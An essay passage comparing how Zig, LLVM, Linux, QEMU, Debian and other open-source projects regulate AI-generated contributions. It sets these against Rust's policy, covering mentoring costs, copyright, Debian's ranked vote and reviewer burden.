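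Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, explains Zig's rule as a bet on contributors. Helping a newcomer finish a first pull request often takes a maintainer longer than writing the change themselves, so the project gains only if the newcomer comes back and becomes more skilled and trusted. Zig's leaders do not claim that AI is useless for programming, and Cro acknowledges that someone could use LLMs and still be a valuable contributor. But most LLM-based contributions to Zig were bad, including code that did not compile and first pull requests of 10,000 lines, and Zig already had more contributors than it could mentor.

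Suppose mentoring a newcomer takes 10 hours, and each one who stays eventually saves the maintainers 200. If one newcomer in ten stays, mentoring saves an average of 20 hours per newcomer. If only one LLM user in 50 stays, it saves an average of four, which is less than the 10 spent. The ban can therefore help even if Zig cannot detect every violation, as long as it deters enough people who were unlikely to stay. It works less well against people who lie. Cro describes contributors who denied using an LLM until their mistaken answers revealed that they had.

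The ban can also keep out improvements. Bun's developers, who were then writing it in Zig, made their own copy of the Zig compiler and used it to compile Bun four times as fast. According to Willison, the ban is why they did not offer the change to Zig.

Cro's reasoning is close to Nelson's complaint about wasted mentoring, but Zig, unlike Rust, banned generated code. Zig does use something like Rust's pre-arranged review, but for changes to the language. Anyone who wants one must first persuade a core team member to file the proposal and champion it.

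### LLVM and Linux leave responsibility with the submitter

A draft of LLVM's policy calls the project's approach "fundamentally liberal". Contributors may use the latest tools, but they must treat the output as a suggestion, and they must review, test and understand everything they submit. Under this draft the contributor is always the author, whereas Rust's policy treats text as LLM-created however much a person edits it.

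LLVM accepts generated code even though it needs correct code as much as Rust does. Rust's compiler depends on LLVM, so that code can reach Rust users whatever rust-lang/rust decides. LLVM does have Alive2, the kind of checking tool that scottmcm wanted for Rust, but it covers only part of LLVM's code.

The Linux kernel used to ask for disclosure of LLM use. In October its maintainers decided that people no longer had to declare it, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), although the headline mentions only maintainers. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has final say over it, called a ban on AI "utterly stupid". Dropping disclosure would be a bigger problem for Rust, because it applies extra conditions to generated code and reviewers need to know a patch's origin to apply them. A project that judges generated code like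 any other can review a patch without that information.

### QEMU's retreat from a copyright ban

QEMU, which lets one kind of computer run software made for another, banned AI-generated code in June 2025 for legal reasons. Its contributors sign a certificate that they have the right to submit their code. Berrangé, in *[PATCH v5 3/3] docs*, argued that nobody could credibly sign it for an LLM's output while the law was unsettled. Berrangé expected this to change and thought it best to "start strict and safe, then relax."

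In May 2026 a QEMU developer proposed relaxing the project's AI policy. Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, noted that projects which accepted AI-assisted code had met no serious legal trouble. But a model might still copy protected code, and QEMU did not consider careful oversight a practical defence. Bonzini therefore wanted to allow LLMs only where QEMU could easily remove the result later: tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. A maintainer could agree to other uses in advance.

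Peter Maydell found a flaw in that last provision. A maintainer can reasonably volunteer for more work if the limit is meant to spare maintainers, but one maintainer should not be able to waive it if it is meant to protect the whole project from the damage of copied code. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might know that some code was too specific to QEMU to have been copied.

Maydell's distinction is a good test of Rust's conditions. A reviewer who volunteers to read generated code accepts the extra work, but cannot accept a soundness bug on behalf of Rust's users. The policy mostly respects this, because newcomers may not submit soundness-critical generated code even if a reviewer is willing to read it. The exemption for members is harder to defend on these grounds. Their expertise may make mistakes less likely, but users would still suffer the consequences.

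Maydell also disliked the idea of LLM-written documentation, because code has to compile and pass tests but only human readers check documentation. Maydell thought documentation should record what the programmers intended, which an LLM cannot know from the code. Tsirkin answered that LLMs help non-native English speakers write more correctly. Rust's ban on LLM-written documentation is consistent with Maydell's argument, but Rust contributors may still have an LLM check their English.

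QEMU adopted new rules in December, as the Russian news site OpenNET reported in *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). The project now accepts small amounts of generated code if the submitter takes responsibility and labels it "AI-used-for:". It has put off a decision on large changes because its developers disagree about them. People must write their own messages to maintainers, but may use AI to correct the grammar. The rules look a good deal like Rust's policy, but this is not evidence of influence, since QEMU had planned from the start to relax its ban.

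### Debian's ballot

Debian's volunteer developers can settle a dispute through a general resolution, a vote open to all of them. In February Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft, *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), partly based on texts by the Linux Foundation, Fedora and Matplotlib. He disclosed that he had improved it with AI tools, one of which had suggested a clause. Developers had put forward eight proposals by the time voting opened on 15 August.

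According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), each developer ranked the eight proposals and "None of the above". A proposal stayed in the running only if at least 49 people ranked it above "None of the above" and more people ranked it above than below. Option 1 needed at least three times as many people to rank it above as below, because it would have amended Debian's founding Social Contract. The count then used the Condorcet method, which compares the remaining proposals in pairs and elects one that beats each of the others.

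| Option | Generated contributions | Disclosure | Against "None of the above" | Against option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban through the Social Contract | Banned | Does not arise | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Allowed | Expected | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Discouraged, and banned in messages | Required | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| 4. Accept for Debian's own work | Allowed | Expected | 259–146 | 115–232 |
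| 5. Responsible use | Allowed | Encouraged | 281–126 | Winner |
| 6. Cautious approach | Allowed but discouraged | Encouraged | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| 7. Created by humans | Banned, but private use allowed | Does not arise | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8. Avoid LLMs for the climate's sake | Discouraged | Appreciated | 225–176 | 154–244 |

Debian (2026) counted votes from 425 of the project's 1,045 developers. Option 5, which neither endorses nor prohibits AI, beat each of the other options. Options 1 and 3 failed the majority test. Under option 5, contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and should seek agreement before making large-scale automated changes.

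The vote gave mixed evidence of support for disclosure rules. *Debian General Resolution* (2026), an AI-assisted comparison of the proposals, describes options 2, 3 and 4 as requiring disclosure, though options 2 and 4 only say that contributors "should" disclose. All three lost to option 5, but option 2 beat option 6, which leaves disclosure voluntary, by 178 votes to 173. Option 2 also asks contributors to check an AI tool's terms of use, so some voters may have preferred option 5 because it adds fewer rules overall.

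The ballot also showed that visible support can be misleading. Seventeen developers formally seconded option 8, the most for any proposal and six more than seconded the winner, yet it lost to the winner by 90 votes. Claims that most Rust members wanted a ban, or that most did not, should therefore be treated with caution, since nobody has counted. Debian's ballots recorded which rules people preferred and which they could accept, but not whether they would leave if they lost.

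Debian's ballot was secret, too. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) found it hard to decide how to vote. He was glad the ballot was secret because it spared people from being scared. Rust's approvals are public, which makes members accountable for blocking a decision, but some may be reluctant to say what they think, as several told Matsakis in February.

In Debian's vote, 126 voters would have preferred no statement to the winning one. Debian could outvote them, whereas Rust's drafters had to win over or accommodate their objectors. Debian's process still took longer, with about six months between Nussbaum's draft and the result, compared with less than four for Rust.

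Debian's reviewers gained little from the decision. Pogorelec points out that they still have only the changed code to judge a package by, as they did a year earlier. Rust's reviewers, by contrast, can insist on disclosure and decline to review generated code. Debian can revise its position more easily, since the winning text allows changes without another vote.

### More bans, and fewer

Some projects have continued to tighten their rules on AI-generated contributions, while others have loosened theirs. COSMIC, a desktop environment written in Rust, excluded generated content in October. In *Add QEP428* (2026), nyalldawson proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS, after a discussion on its mailing list in September. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reported in November that Libreboot, which makes free startup firmware for computers, had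 dropped its total ban. The project now tries to reduce AI-generated contributions but allows exceptions when necessary.

In September, a controversial proposal for an official AI policy at KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux, prompted a response from Petridis (2026), a contributor to GNOME, another desktop project. *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* argues that such policies exist to shape social norms, and that the projects writing them have misunderstood this. On this view, a ban can be worthwhile even if nobody can enforce it. Debian's option 1 relied on the same idea. Its text described it as a statement of intent that its supporters trusted the community to follow.

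Rust's drafters tried to avoid taking a moral position, but their rules probably shape norms anyway, because a special channel and a label mark generated code as unusual. The experienced contributor who objected to a "presumption of inferiority" read a judgement of AI-assisted work into rules that were meant to be practical.

### Who has taken up Rust's text?

Gard Spreemann, who proposed Debian's option 7, wrote that the policies of Rust and GCC, a collection of compilers, had inspired it. Like Rust's policy, it treated private help from AI differently from published output. Developers could use AI to explore, research, analyse and criticise, but could not contribute what it generated. It was stricter than Rust's policy about code because it had no equivalent of Rust's experiment. A small majority of voters found it acceptable, but it lost to options 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

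The Crystal forum discussed Rust's policy in the thread *Rust's LLM policy* but announced no decision to adopt it. One regular user of LLMs opposed a complete ban because they usually had an LLM write the first draft of their pull requests. Others preferred the policy of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, and one particularly liked that it expects discussion with reviewers to remain human. Several posts carried a note that an LLM had translated them from Japanese. Zig's rules would have forbidden those posts, while Rust's would have allowed them with that note, though Rust prefers to see the original as well.

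### Different needs and different ways of deciding

Some of the differences follow from what the projects make. Debian mostly packages other people's programs, so banning its own contributors from using LLMs would not have kept generated code out of the system it distributes. Even option 3, which called on everyone to reject LLMs, described a complete ban as impractical for this reason. Rust can control what enters its repository, and its soundness guarantee is a reason to restrict some parts more than others.

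A project's licence doesn't seem to determine its policy on generated code. QEMU's developers cite its copyleft (share-alike) licence as a reason to care where code comes from. But Linux also has a copyleft licence and accepts generated code, so QEMU's licence may explain why its developers worried about copyright without having determined their policy.

Projects that are short of reviewers have also chosen different rules. In *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), the Godot Foundation described the same trouble at the game engine Godot as at Rust and Zig. It wrote that reviewers find tedious work rewarding when it teaches a future maintainer, and demoralising when their advice goes to a machine. Zig responded to the loss of that reward with a ban, while Rust lets reviewers volunteer for generated code. The two projects differ most clearly in who had to agree. A few like-minded leaders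 can adopt a ban, but in Rust a handful of people could have blocked one.

Governance also helps explain why Rust's policy is so long. NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux, adopted a much shorter one two days after Rust's announcement. It's FOSS reported that Josephine Pfeiffer of Red Hat wrote it and merged it herself after a maintainer approved it. Contributors must write their own descriptions and discuss their own patches, and the project closes large generated changes that no person has read line by line. Rust's policy has similar rules, but it also contains the exceptions, definitions and safeguards that its 30 approvers needed before they could accept it.
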